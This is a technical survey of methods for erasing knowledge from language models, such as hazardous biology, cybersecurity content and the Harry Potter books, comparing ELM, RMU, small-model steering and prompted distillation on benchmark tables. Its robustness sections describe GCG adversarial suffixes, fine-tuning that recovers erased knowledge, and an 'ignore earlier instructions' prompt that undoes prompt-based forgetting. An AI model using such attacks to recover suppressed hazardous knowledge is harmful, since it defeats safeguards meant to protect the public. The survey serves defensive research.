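1. The original model receives a prompt from the forget set and generates a reply under the expert–novice formula. Gandikota and colleagues add each new token to the context they steer toward, and don't count it as part of the harmful context. For consistency, they also insert a stock remark after the prompt, to the effect that the concept is harmful and the conversation should turn to something more fun.
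2. The student reads the prompt and the reply together, but the loss counts only the generated tokens. The student therefore never trains on predicting the hazardous text in the prompt.

The student therefore learns to change the subject, and Gandikota and colleagues say that a developer can alter this behaviour by rewriting the stock remark. Their ideal is a model that never encountered the concept, but a remark about the concept's danger implies that the model already knows it.

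The formula also seems to omit part of how the replies are generated. If the generator chose the token with the highest ratio at every step, its replies would probably be incoherent, yet students trained on them mostly write grammatical sentences. Some other control, such as a lower strength during generation or a restriction to plausible tokens, probably keeps the training text readable.

Training changes only a small part of the network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

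$$W = W_0 + BA$$

At rank 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 33,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion weights, Gandikota and colleagues adapted the attention and feed-forward parts of layers 4 to 7. The weight file of the released adapter, Bau Lab's *elm-zephyr-7b-beta*, is 5.25 megabytes. At four bytes per number, that is about 1.3 million trained values, or 0.02 percent of the model.

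The choice of early layers follows earlier work that traced much of a model's factual recall to its early and middle layers. The sweep supported this choice, since later layers gave weaker erasure. Varying the rank produced no clear trend. Such a small adapter probably can't reproduce the extreme targets at every position, which may be one reason training toward them doesn't wreck the model.

In the revised version of their paper, Gandikota and colleagues extended the experiments to Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. They treat the fluency loss as an addition for smaller models and left it out for these two. A plausible explanation is that a larger model has more capacity to change its predictions on hazardous text while keeping nearby text grammatical, so it has less need for the fluency loss. For the small models, the loss mattered a great deal.

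### Biology and cybersecurity questions

The main test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25 percent. They serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without asking for it directly. One biology question asks how a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus contributes to cancer, and a cybersecurity question asks how to list the options of a module in Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer break-ins. A low score means the model lacks background knowledge that an attacker would probably need, or at least can't use it in this format.

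Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with two methods that work on a model's internal states. RMU, which came out with WMDP, trains the model so that hazardous text produces amplified random activations in its early layers. RepNoise combines gradient ascent with training that turns the internal representations of harmful text into noise. MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects with four options per question, measures what the model keeps:

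| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 67.6 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| | ELM | 28.7 | 26.4 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 |
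| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 |

On Zephyr, the biology score fell from 39.4 points above chance to 4.7, an 88 percent reduction in the margin. Gandikota and colleagues describe the results across all the models as near random. That description fits the cybersecurity scores but overstates the erasure in biology, where the erased Llama-3-8B still scores 8.3 points above chance, down from 46.2. MMLU fell by about 2 points on Zephyr and the instruction-tuned Llama, and by 4 to 5 points on the other two models.

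On these three scores, ELM is no better than RMU. The two are within a point of each other on both hazardous subjects, and RMU keeps slightly more of its MMLU score. They also hurt performance on school subjects close to the erased ones by similar amounts. Gandikota and colleagues call ELM's loss on those subjects slight when they present the comparison and "noticable" when they list the method's limitations. A contrast with a novice would be expected to cause this kind of loss, because a novice in bioweapons also knows less biology. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) edit selected features inside the weights instead of fine-tuning, and report improvements of up to 31 percent in sparing other knowledge.

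ELM's advantage over RMU is that the model writes more fluently after erasure. Gandikota and colleagues measured this with reverse perplexity. They gave the erased model WMDP questions without the answer options, let it write up to 500 tokens, and had a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, measure how improbable the text was. Zephyr's replies scored 6.0 before erasure, about 11 after ELM, and about 25 after RMU or RepNoise. After RMU, the model's replies to hazardous questions were often gibberish, which reveals that someone has tampered with it.

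### Which parts do the work

An ablation on Zephyr separates the contributions of the three losses. In some variants, Gandikota and colleagues removed a loss. In others, they kept the loss but replaced its target, using random values instead of the target logits for the erase loss and random Wikipedia excerpts instead of the generated replies for the fluency loss.

| Variant | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
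|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random erase targets | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
| Random fluency text | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 13.1 |
| Both random | 51.3 | 30.6 | 58.4 | 9.5 |

The random-target rows are the best evidence that the expert–novice contrast matters. Random targets lowered the biology score by only 6.5 points, compared with 34.7 for the real targets. Noise in the teacher doesn't make Zephyr forget biology, so the prompts must supply useful information about which predictions to change.

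On cybersecurity, however, random targets lowered the score almost as much as the real ones, to 28.7 compared with 27.2. Zephyr's score on this subject was lower to begin with, and any disturbance may be enough to reduce it. A drop in the cybersecurity score is therefore weak evidence of the teacher's quality.

None of the variants drops the expert prompt and trains the student directly on the novice's predictions, or keeps the contrast at a strength of 1 or 2. So they show that ELM's target is better than noise on biology, but not that the target needs to be a ratio.

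Without the retain loss, MMLU fell to 23.6, about what guessing would score. The erase loss alone therefore damages the model far beyond the erased subject, as gradient ascent does, even though it gives the model a defined target and not just a penalty. That fits the arithmetic at η = 500, where the target is often far from anything the model would normally write.

Without the fluency loss, ELM's writing scored 29.8, worse than the RMU model's 24.8, and its sample reply was a row of dots. So the contrast lowers the WMDP score, but ELM's one clear advantage over RMU, its fluency, comes from a separate loss. Training on the generated replies gave somewhat better fluency than training on random Wikipedia text, at 11.0 against 13.1. Gandikota and colleagues found that student models trained on Wikipedia wrote grammatical sentences that had nothing to do with the question.

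Reverse perplexity can also mislead because it favors predictable text, including repetition. The variant with both targets random has a better score than full ELM, yet its sample reply is a numbered list of the same meaningless word. The variant without the erase loss scored 2.7, far below the original model's 6.0, but training on guided replies probably didn't double the quality of Zephyr's prose. Similarly, on the base version of Llama-3-8B, ELM lowered reverse perplexity from 9.1 to 4.5 while the model's grade on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers scored by GPT-4o, fell from 5.6 to 4.8. A high score is a good sign of gibberish, but a low score doesn't establish that a reply makes sense, and Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that some of ELM's fluent replies lack meaningful content.

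### Probes, attacks and relearning

A low multiple-choice score could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer uses it when asked. To check for remaining knowledge, Gandikota and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the model's internal state at each layer. For ELM and RMU, probe accuracy stayed close to 25 percent at every layer. It was higher for RepNoise, particularly on cybersecurity.

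Both ELM and RMU produced activations of abnormal size in the early layers when given hazardous text. RMU's activations stayed abnormal through all the later layers, whereas ELM's returned to normal around the middle of the network. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that the disruption in the late layers spoils RMU's writing. That explanation calls for caution because ELM without its fluency loss wrote worse than RMU. The paper reports no activation sizes for that variant, so the explanation remains untested.

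They also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of nonsense tokens that makes a model begin a forbidden answer when added to a question. With a 20-token string, the attack succeeded on the original models within 200 search steps, while the ELM models produced nothing about the erased subject even after more than 5,000. In the published examples, the RMU and RepNoise models also replied with unrelated or broken text, so the attack distinguishes the erased models from the originals, but not ELM from RMU or RepNoise.

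Someone with the weights can also try to recover the erased knowledge by fine-tuning. When Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned the erased Zephyr on the forget set, its biology score rose from 29.7 to 42.2, regaining about a third of the accuracy it had lost from the original 64.4. Some of that gain could be new learning, since the fine-tuning text covers the subject of the questions, and the result doesn't separate new learning from recovery. Still, it seems more likely that much of the knowledge remained in layers the adapter never changed than that a short period of training rebuilt it from 5,000 excerpts.

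Other researchers have seen the same problem in similar methods. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (2025) summarizes eight months of small experiments with many loss functions and ways of altering weights. Nearly all the methods made the model do badly on the forget set, but fine-tuning typically restored its accuracy almost immediately.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*. They point out that most erasure methods edit the feed-forward layers and leave the token embeddings alone. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network, and the embedding of a token such as "Hogwarts" already carries some knowledge. Suslik and colleagues erased 18 concepts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, then fine-tuned each erased model on a few paragraphs about its concept. Llama models erased with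 earlier methods returned to between 70 and 76 percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions. With the best combination of an earlier method and embedding removal, they regained only 35 percent.

Their main comparison covers RMU, two methods that edit internal features, and one method of their own, but not ELM. ELM's adapter also leaves the embeddings unchanged, so it could have the same weakness. The recovery figures can't be compared directly with ELM's 42.2 because the questions, models and fine-tuning texts all differ.

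Suslik and colleagues also asked each question in two formats, and erased models did much better when choosing among options than when writing the answer themselves. Llama after RMU, for example, answered 22.8 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 4.2 percent of the open ones. This supports the use of multiple choice for ELM, because a method that only stops a model from bringing up a subject can look successful when the model writes freely, even if the model can still pick the right answer from a list.

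### Harry Potter with four options

That was the weakness Lynch and colleagues found in the 2023 method with their two-option trivia questions. Gandikota and colleagues expanded those questions to four options and compared the model that Eldan and Russinovich released with ELM and RMU on Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Method | Harry Potter questions | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4 | 47.0 | 3.6 |
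| RMU | 51.0 | 44.2 | 3.7 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's released model | 58.6 | 43.1 | 3.4 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 45.3 | 3.4 |

The released model kept 81 percent of the original's margin above chance, while ELM kept 32 percent. ELM lost 1.7 points on MMLU, compared with 3.9 for the released model, and the two models' text was equally predictable.

ELM's larger drop doesn't by itself show whether prompting works better than a reinforced model, because the two methods differed in other ways. ELM trained on only 3,000 excerpts from the novels, used a different loss and a separate retain set, and confined its adapter to a few layers. Eldan and Russinovich also tuned their method to lower the familiarity score, not accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The table omits Wang and colleagues' RKLU, which would have been a closer comparison.

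The RMU row is also weak evidence. Gandikota and colleagues used a different Harry Potter dataset for RMU because it did much worse on the one they used for ELM, and they say a more thorough search for settings might change the result. Later tests by Suslik and colleagues partly support this. Across a set of concepts that included Harry Potter, tuned RMU lowered Llama-3.1's score to 22.8 percent, which is below chance, but lowered the smaller Gemma model's score only to 43.4 percent.

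ELM was also less successful on the novels than on hazardous biology, where it left 12 percent of the margin on Zephyr. The two tests used different models and questions, but the difference in subject may also matter. Biology experts use vocabulary that a novice wouldn't, so the expert and novice prompts lead to different predictions. Knowledge of a popular story consists largely of names, and a casual reader knows most of them. If the novice prompt also makes "Ron" and "Hermione" likely, the ratio for those names stays close to 1, and the contrast has little effect on them.

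## 2024 to 2026: the difference between two small auxiliary models

Better wording can't make a novice prompt fully convincing, because the prompted model still has everything it learned. A small model can actually lack the knowledge. Training one takes little enough compute that a developer can train one copy on the forget set and another without it, using ordinary fine-tuning and no penalty that could grow without limit. The difference between their logits then steers the large model. This only requires the large model's logits, so developers don't have to train a full-sized reinforced model.

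The first methods of this kind, in 2024, used small models but trained them differently.

### Offset unlearning and the subtracted assistant

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, steered Llama2-13b-chat with two copies of the 7-billion-parameter version:

$$\hat z = z + \alpha\,(z_{o'} - z_o)$$

The copies $o$ and $o'$ start out identical, so the logit offset starts at zero. Training then changes only $o'$, using a standard unlearning loss such as gradient ascent on the combined prediction.

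On TOFU, with 10 invented authors to forget, Huang and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate until its answers overlapped with the true ones about as much as the retrained model's did. With gradient ascent, the offset version scored 75.0 on questions about real authors, compared with 52.3 for fine-tuning the large model directly. On the invented authors it was supposed to keep, the offset version scored only 41.0, compared with 51.2 for direct fine-tuning and 95.8 for the retrained model. Moving the penalty into a small model therefore protected knowledge about real authors, but not about the remaining invented authors, who are most like those in the forget set.

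Ji, Liu and colleagues, in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, published the same year, got rid of the penalty. They trained a single assistant to remember the forget set and to know nothing else, then subtracted its logits:

$$\hat z = z - \alpha\,z_a$$

On retained text, the assistant is trained toward a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same logit, so subtracting its logits has no effect. If the forget set is a biography of Newton, the subtraction lowers the logit of "physicist" after "Isaac Newton was a famous" but should leave a sentence about Aristotle unchanged. Both training losses have a minimum, so training can't push either one without limit, as gradient ascent does with its loss.

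The assistant consists of the first 8 of the large model's 32 layers and its output layer, all frozen, plus a LoRA adapter with fewer than 20 million trainable parameters. Ji and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.75 on TOFU and 0.5 on the Harry Potter novels. When forgetting 10 percent of the TOFU authors, they got a forget quality of 0.52 with no loss of utility. This result depended heavily on extra data from GPT-3.5, which consisted of paraphrases of the forget set and deliberately wrong answers. Without either, the forget quality was $10^{-7}$. Adding the paraphrases alone raised it to 0.51, and the wrong answers mainly protected utility. This fits Wang and colleagues' complaint that a reinforced model learns the exact wording and generalises poorly.

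A single assistant learns the forget set's ordinary English along with its facts, so subtracting its logits can also suppress words that have nothing to do with those facts. Suppose Harry Potter introduces himself with "My name is", and the large model and the assistant both give "Harry" a probability of 0.95 and "Jack" 0.05. Subtracting the assistant's logits at $\alpha = 0.75$ lowers "Harry" to 0.68, although no knowledge of the novels is involved. If two small models give the same probabilities as each other, their difference is zero and "Harry" stays at 0.95.

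### One small model with the forget set and one without

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, fine-tuned one copy of a small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, then subtracted $\alpha$ times the difference in their log-probabilities from the large model's prediction. For Llama2-13B, the small models were copies of Llama2-7B. The method trains no student, so it applies only during text generation.

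They also proved that a suppression strength of $\alpha = 1/m$ recovers the retrained model's predictions exactly if, for every token, the difference between the small models is $m$ times the difference between the large model and its retrained version. These differences won't be proportional for every token in real models, but the result shows that $\alpha$ corrects for a contrast between the small models that is weaker or stronger than the one the large model needs.

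Their second benchmark was MUSE, in which Lee and colleagues set out six requirements for unlearning. Three concern the data owner, who needs the model to stop reciting the text, stop answering questions about it, and show no sign of having been trained on it. The other three concern the developer, who needs the method to preserve the model's other knowledge and handle large forget sets and repeated requests. The news task uses BBC articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to keep.

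The recitation score again measures how closely the model's continuations match the originals. The privacy score comes from a membership inference attack, a statistical test that guesses from a model's predictions whether a passage was in its training data. Lee and colleagues measure how well the test separates the forget set from unseen articles, using a figure called AUC, and compare this with the retrained model:

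$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A score of zero is ideal. A negative score means the forgotten articles are still too familiar to the model, and a positive score means they are suspiciously unfamiliar. At −100 percent, the test identifies the forget set without error. Only one of the eight methods in the original benchmark avoided severe leakage.

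Suriyakumar and colleagues got these results on the news task:

| Suppression strength | Recitation | Questions, forget set | Questions, retain set | Privacy leakage, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 1.1 |
| α = 0.1 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 43.1 | −100 |
| α = 0.5 | 26.9 | 41.0 | 45.7 | −99.9 |
| α = 1.0 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 | 9.6 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the model had nearly stopped reciting the articles, but the test still identified them almost perfectly. At $\alpha = 1.0$, all four scores were close to the retrained model's.

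They also tried a clipped version, which lowers probabilities but never raises them, like the ReLU formula of 2023. Because it compares log-probabilities, it avoids the zero-point problem of raw logits. On the news task, the clipped version forgot less, with a recitation score of 27.1 and a privacy leakage of −80 percent. It did better only when they had no clean small model and used one that had gone through negative preference optimization. Clipping then kept the retain-set question score at 39.3, while the full difference lowered it to 28.1. This fits Eldan and Russinovich's preference for the ReLU, since their less-informed model also had some knowledge of the novels.

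The need for a clean model also limits the method. Suriyakumar and colleagues skipped the Harry Potter half of MUSE because they would have had to pretrain a new model that didn't know the novels. The BBC articles were written after Llama 2's training data ended, so any version of Llama 2 could serve as the clean model.

### Divergence Decoding

Divergence Decoding, which Merchant and Levy presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, uses the same kind of pair. In their notation, $P$ is the large model, $p$ the small model that knows the forget set, and $q$ the small model that doesn't. The linear version is

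$$\hat\ell = \ell_P + \alpha\,(\ell_q - \ell_p)$$

where $\ell$ stands for a model's logits. It has no ReLU, so it can raise tokens as well as lower them.

The second version ranks the tokens instead of scaling their differences. It sets the logits of the $k$ most divergent tokens to minus infinity and leaves the others unchanged:

$$\hat\ell_i = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if token } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } \ell_p - \ell_q \\ \ell_{P,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

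The published equation ranks tokens by $\ell_P - \ell_q$, with a capital $P$, which would compare the large model with the clean small one. The capital is probably a misprint, because Merchant and Levy otherwise describe steering by the difference between the two small models. Comparing the large model with a small one would also mix the effect of training on the forget set with everything else the large model has learned.

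In the three-token example from the start of the report, where the better-informed model favours both "Ron" and "Hermione", $k = 2$ blocks both names and leaves "his", no matter how strongly the model prefers each name. The drawback is that the rank version blocks $k$ tokens at every position, even when the two small models agree and the largest differences are only noise. The linear version changes almost nothing there.

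Setting a logit to minus infinity would also ruin the privacy test, because the loss on a forgotten passage would be infinite. For their evaluation, Merchant and Levy instead set each blocked token's logit to the $k$-th largest logit in the original prediction. At $k = 20$, a blocked name is as likely as the large model's twentieth most likely token. Taken literally, this rule would also raise the logit of a blocked token that had ranked below twentieth.

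### Why both small models need similar training

For the news task in MUSE, Merchant and Levy fine-tuned two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, $p$ on only the forget set and $q$ on only the retain set. For TOFU, where forgetting 10 percent of the authors means forgetting 400 questions and keeping 3,600, they trained $p$ on all 4,000 questions and $q$ on the 3,600. They explain that if $p$ had been trained on only the 400, the two models would have had such different amounts of fine-tuning that the contrast would reflect the size of the datasets.

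Writing each model as a starting point plus the effects of its training shows the reason. This is only rough bookkeeping, because the effects of training don't add exactly:

| Training | Better informed, $p$ | Less informed, $q$ | Difference, $q - p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | start + forget | start + retain | retain − forget |
| Matched | start + retain + forget | start + retain | −forget |

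With separate training, the offset adds the effect of the retain set to a large model that has already learned that set. This effect includes answer style and anything else that nine times as much training changes, and $\alpha$ multiplies all of it. With matched training, whatever both small models learned from the retain set cancels out.

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained their TOFU pair separately, which may explain the odd result that their steered models had higher utility than the retrained model, about 62 percent compared with 45 percent when they steered Llama2-70B with a 13-billion-parameter pair. They credit contrastive decoding, which others have found improves text. But an offset that adds knowledge of the retained authors a second time would also raise utility. In tests on the 13-billion-parameter model, the probability of the true answers about retained authors rose from 0.33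 in the baseline, apparently the retrained model, to 0.65, with large differences between runs. The scores on real authors changed much less.

The same reasoning applies to the reinforced model of 2023. Eldan and Russinovich compared a model trained further on the Harry Potter novels with one that had no extra training. The difference includes everything the extra training did, such as making a chat model more inclined to write narrative prose or more familiar with fantasy in general. A fairer control would be a second copy of the base model, trained for equally long on other fantasy novels. Subtracting its logits from the reinforced model's would cancel much of the shared genre and leave more of what is specific to Harry Potter.

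Nobody has published that comparison, but the MUSE results fit the idea. Subtracting a model reinforced on BBC articles roughly halved the question-answering score on the retained articles, to 28.3. Suriyakumar and colleagues' pair, whose clean model had also trained on BBC articles, scored 43.9 on the same task, close to the retrained model's 46.2. The two experiments used different large models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

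Merchant and Levy made a better-matched pair in an experiment with an image generator. They randomly divided ImageNet's dog breeds into a half to forget and a half to keep, and fine-tuned one copy of the generator on each. At $\alpha = 1$, a judging model's average confidence that a picture showed the requested breed fell from 97 to 20 percent for the forgotten half and stayed at 96 percent for the kept half. The pictures of forgotten breeds also got worse, and another judging model chose them over the original generator's pictures in only 38 percent of side-by-side comparisons.

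### Results on TOFU and MUSE

For TOFU, Merchant and Levy steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a pair of 1-billion-parameter ones. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, and higher is better in every column:

| Method | Overall | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
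| Linear, α = 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rank, k = 20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Distilled into one model | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| 2023 subtraction, α = 3 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Subtracted assistant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Offset unlearning | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

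The linear version came within 0.03 of the retrained model on each of the three component scores. The rank version had a higher overall score, but it beat the retrained model by forgetting more than retraining would, which lowered its privacy score. The higher overall score therefore doesn't mean that it better imitates a model never trained on the data.

TOFU is close to the best case for this method. All the relevant data fits into 4,000 questions, so $q$ is a small version of the retrained model. A developer who wants to remove part of a large pretraining corpus would have to train $q$ on a much smaller sample of the data.

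The older methods' low scores may also partly reflect how hard each method is to tune for someone who didn't invent it. Ji and colleagues had reported no loss of utility for their assistant. When they tested offset unlearning, using their own implementation because they found no official code, it answered some questions with an endless string of "yes".

On MUSE, Divergence Decoding was only slightly better than the strongest earlier methods at stopping the model from answering questions about the news articles, and worse at stopping it from reciting them. Merchant and Levy point out that recitation tests use the training text itself, so a simple filter that recognises the passage can do very well. A small model's general understanding should help more when the question paraphrases the text. The rank version did better than the linear one on recitation and slightly worse on questions. In tests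 of growing forget sets and repeated requests, nearly all the methods were within the margin of error of each other, so Divergence Decoding had no clear advantage there.

Merchant and Levy also replaced the two small models with trigram models, which predict a word from the two before it by counting how often each sequence occurs. The scores come from tables, so this steering takes almost no computation. It worked surprisingly well in some MUSE settings, mostly on questions worded much like the articles, but failed almost entirely on TOFU. A trigram model can stop a language model from copying a sentence, but it cannot recognise the same fact in different words.

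Another test checked whether the forgotten answer comes back under repeated sampling. An answer with a 5 percent chance per sample has a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20 samples, so a model that looks safe when sampled once may still leak. The distilled model leaked as little as the retrained one, and the linear and rank versions stayed competitive. Repeated sampling is a milder attack than an optimised string of nonsense tokens or further fine-tuning, so these results give little evidence of whether the models would resist someone who has the weights and wants the knowledge back.

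The small models don't have to come from the same family as the large one. Merchant and Levy built a table that matches tokens between vocabularies and used small models from the OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families. They describe the results as close to those of the same-family pair, but the overall scores on TOFU were between 0.44 and 0.59, well below 0.78.

### Why 1.5 is not a weaker setting than 5 or 8

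The linear version worked best on TOFU at $\alpha = 1.5$, compared with 5 in the 2023 paper and 8 in RKLU's tests on personal information. The smaller $\alpha$ doesn't mean that it changes the logits less, because the right strength depends on how large the contrast is to begin with, as the result from Suriyakumar and colleagues shows.

Suppose that a model gives the answer it should forget a probability of 0.90 and that a retrained model would give it 0.05. Counting all other tokens as one, the log-odds of the answer have to fall by 5.14. The needed strength is this number divided by the difference in log-odds between the two contrasted models. With invented probabilities for three pairs:

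| Contrasted pair | Less informed | Better informed | Difference in log-odds | α needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models without and with the forget set | 0.115 | 0.80 | 3.43 | 1.5 |
| Original and reinforced model | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 5.2 |
| Original and reinforced model, less extra training | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.65 | 8.0 |

All three pairs end at 0.05. A reinforced model needs a large multiplier because further training adds little to what the original already knows, and the ReLU increases the multiplier further. The values for other methods differ for similar reasons. The best trigram setting for questions on MUSE was $\alpha = 10$, while offset unlearning fixes $\alpha$ at 1 during training, so its small model learns the right scale. Huang and colleagues then varied $\alpha$ after training and asked about an invented author of geology books. The answer was still correct at 0.5,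 fluent but wrong (mythology) at 1, and gibberish at 2 and 5.

The best $\alpha$ also depends on the size of the auxiliary models. Merchant and Levy got their best privacy score at an $\alpha$ of about 1.4 to 1.5 with the 1-billion-parameter pair, and at 1.2 with a 3-billion-parameter pair. The larger pair should need less amplification if its differences are closer in size to those of the large model.

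The best setting also depends on the measurement. Merchant and Levy report that an $\alpha$ of about 1.5 and a $k$ of about 20 best balance forgetting too little and too much on both benchmarks. But on MUSE, the settings that came closest to matching the retrained model were $\alpha = 0.8$ to $1.0$ for questions and $k = 100$ to $200$ for recitation. Going past the balance point pushes an answer's probability below what it would naturally be. On TOFU, raising $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 4 improved the memorisation score from 0.56 to 0.83 but cut the privacy score from 0.95 to 0.63 and utility from 1.00 to 0.82.

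### Distilling the pair into one model

Steering requires running two small models alongside the large one. If the small models have $n$ parameters each and the large one has $N$, this adds roughly $2n/N$ to the computation, or 25 percent for the pair used on TOFU. The delay is under 0.1 percent in most set-ups if the small models run in parallel on other processors. The developer also has to keep $p$, a model trained specifically to know the unwanted text.

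Distillation removes both problems. Merchant and Levy froze the linear system as the teacher and trained the large model to match it on the forget set, with no loss on retained text. Their objective is

$$T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\ell_P}{T}\right)\Big\|\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\hat\ell}{T}\right)\right)$$

The temperature $T$ divides all the logits, so a value above 1 flattens both distributions and gives unlikely tokens more influence. The best setting on TOFU was 1.5. Merchant and Levy call the formula standard distillation, but it is reverse KL because the student's distribution comes first. Wang and colleagues had found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL.

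On TOFU, the student's overall score was 0.73, below the teacher's 0.78 but above the scores of every earlier method in the comparison. The student also beat those methods at most combinations of temperature and learning rate. On MUSE, the results varied less predictably with these settings. The gradient of the distillation loss was largest in the middle layers, so training adjusts more than the last layers.

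Merchant and Levy also calculated how much use a model must get before distillation takes less total compute than steering. With the TOFU model sizes, ten epochs of training and a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, their formula gives about 104 million tokens. A one-off study might never process that many, in which case steering takes less compute.

Merchant and Levy seem to be the first to distill the difference between two small auxiliary models into a larger one, and theirs is the only method in this section that leaves behind a single model with changed weights. They write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to link logit steering back to a single model through distillation, but that claim is too broad. Eldan and Russinovich trained a student on the top token of a subtracted prediction in 2023, and Wang and colleagues trained one on the whole subtracted distribution in June 2024,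 in a paper missing from Merchant and Levy's reference list. Both earlier methods used a reinforced copy of the full model.

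## 2026: prompted teachers that skip the subtraction

Merchant and Levy had to train two small models before they could teach the large one. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, January 2026) creates its teacher with only an instruction, a sentence in front of each question telling the model to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student is a copy of the same model that receives the question without the instruction and is trained to respond as the teacher does.

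DUET still fits the general formula $\hat z = z + \alpha\,(z_a - z_b)$, where $a$ is the prompted model and $b$ is the unprompted one. The unprompted model is also the model to be changed, so $z = z_b$. At $\alpha = 1$, these two terms cancel and leave $z_a$, the prompted model's own prediction. DUET therefore uses a contrast between two prompts at a strength of 1, while ELM uses a novice/expert ratio at a strength of 500.

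Prompting alone would take even less compute, but a user can override the prompt. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 500 questions about the novels and measured how much its replies overlapped with the true answers. The score was 40.0 without the prompt and 4.5 with it, but rose to 37.6 when the question also told the model to ignore earlier instructions. The trained student scored 6.0, and 7.3 under the same attack.

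DUET's training set had 100 questions about the books (1,319 tokens) and 914 tokens of unrelated questions, while Eldan and Russinovich used 3.1 million tokens. DUET needs no answers and no copy of the novels, because the teacher supplies the forgetting target. It trains only on the first token of the reply, on the theory that the opening largely determines the rest.

### Matching a thousand raw logits

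The loss compares the student's logits with the teacher's on the $K$ tokens that the teacher rates highest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x}\;\sum_{i \in C_K(x)} \ell\big(z_i^{S}(x) - z_i^{T}(p, x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a question, $p$ is the instruction, $C_K(x)$ is the teacher's list of top tokens, and $S$ and $T$ mark the student and the teacher. The function $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones, so a few extreme logits can't dominate training. Zhong and colleagues set $K$ to 1,000.

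They give two reasons for this choice. First, probabilities show only how tokens compare with each other, while raw logits also have an absolute size. Second, most of the vocabulary has no chance of being chosen, so matching all of it adds noise and computation.

Softmax ignores any constant added to every logit, but the absolute size of the logits matters here because the loss covers only part of the vocabulary. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, analyse the usual alternative, which keeps the teacher's top tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and trains the student on them with KL. In their example, the student matches the teacher perfectly and has 20 percent of its probability outside the list. Subtracting 1.79 from every listed logit triples that share to 60 percent, and the loss stays at zero. Their experiments showed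 the same drift. After ordinary distillation with a list of 256 tokens and no other loss, a student had 7.8 percent of its probability outside the list, compared with 2.2 percent for its teacher and 4.7 percent for a student trained on the full vocabulary. DUET's loss would penalise the subtraction in the example at every listed token, although it doesn't act directly on tokens outside the list.

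The evidence on the size of the list is mixed:

| Tokens matched | Overlap, forget questions | Overlap, retained questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| 5,000 | 9.6 | 74.6 | 59.4 |

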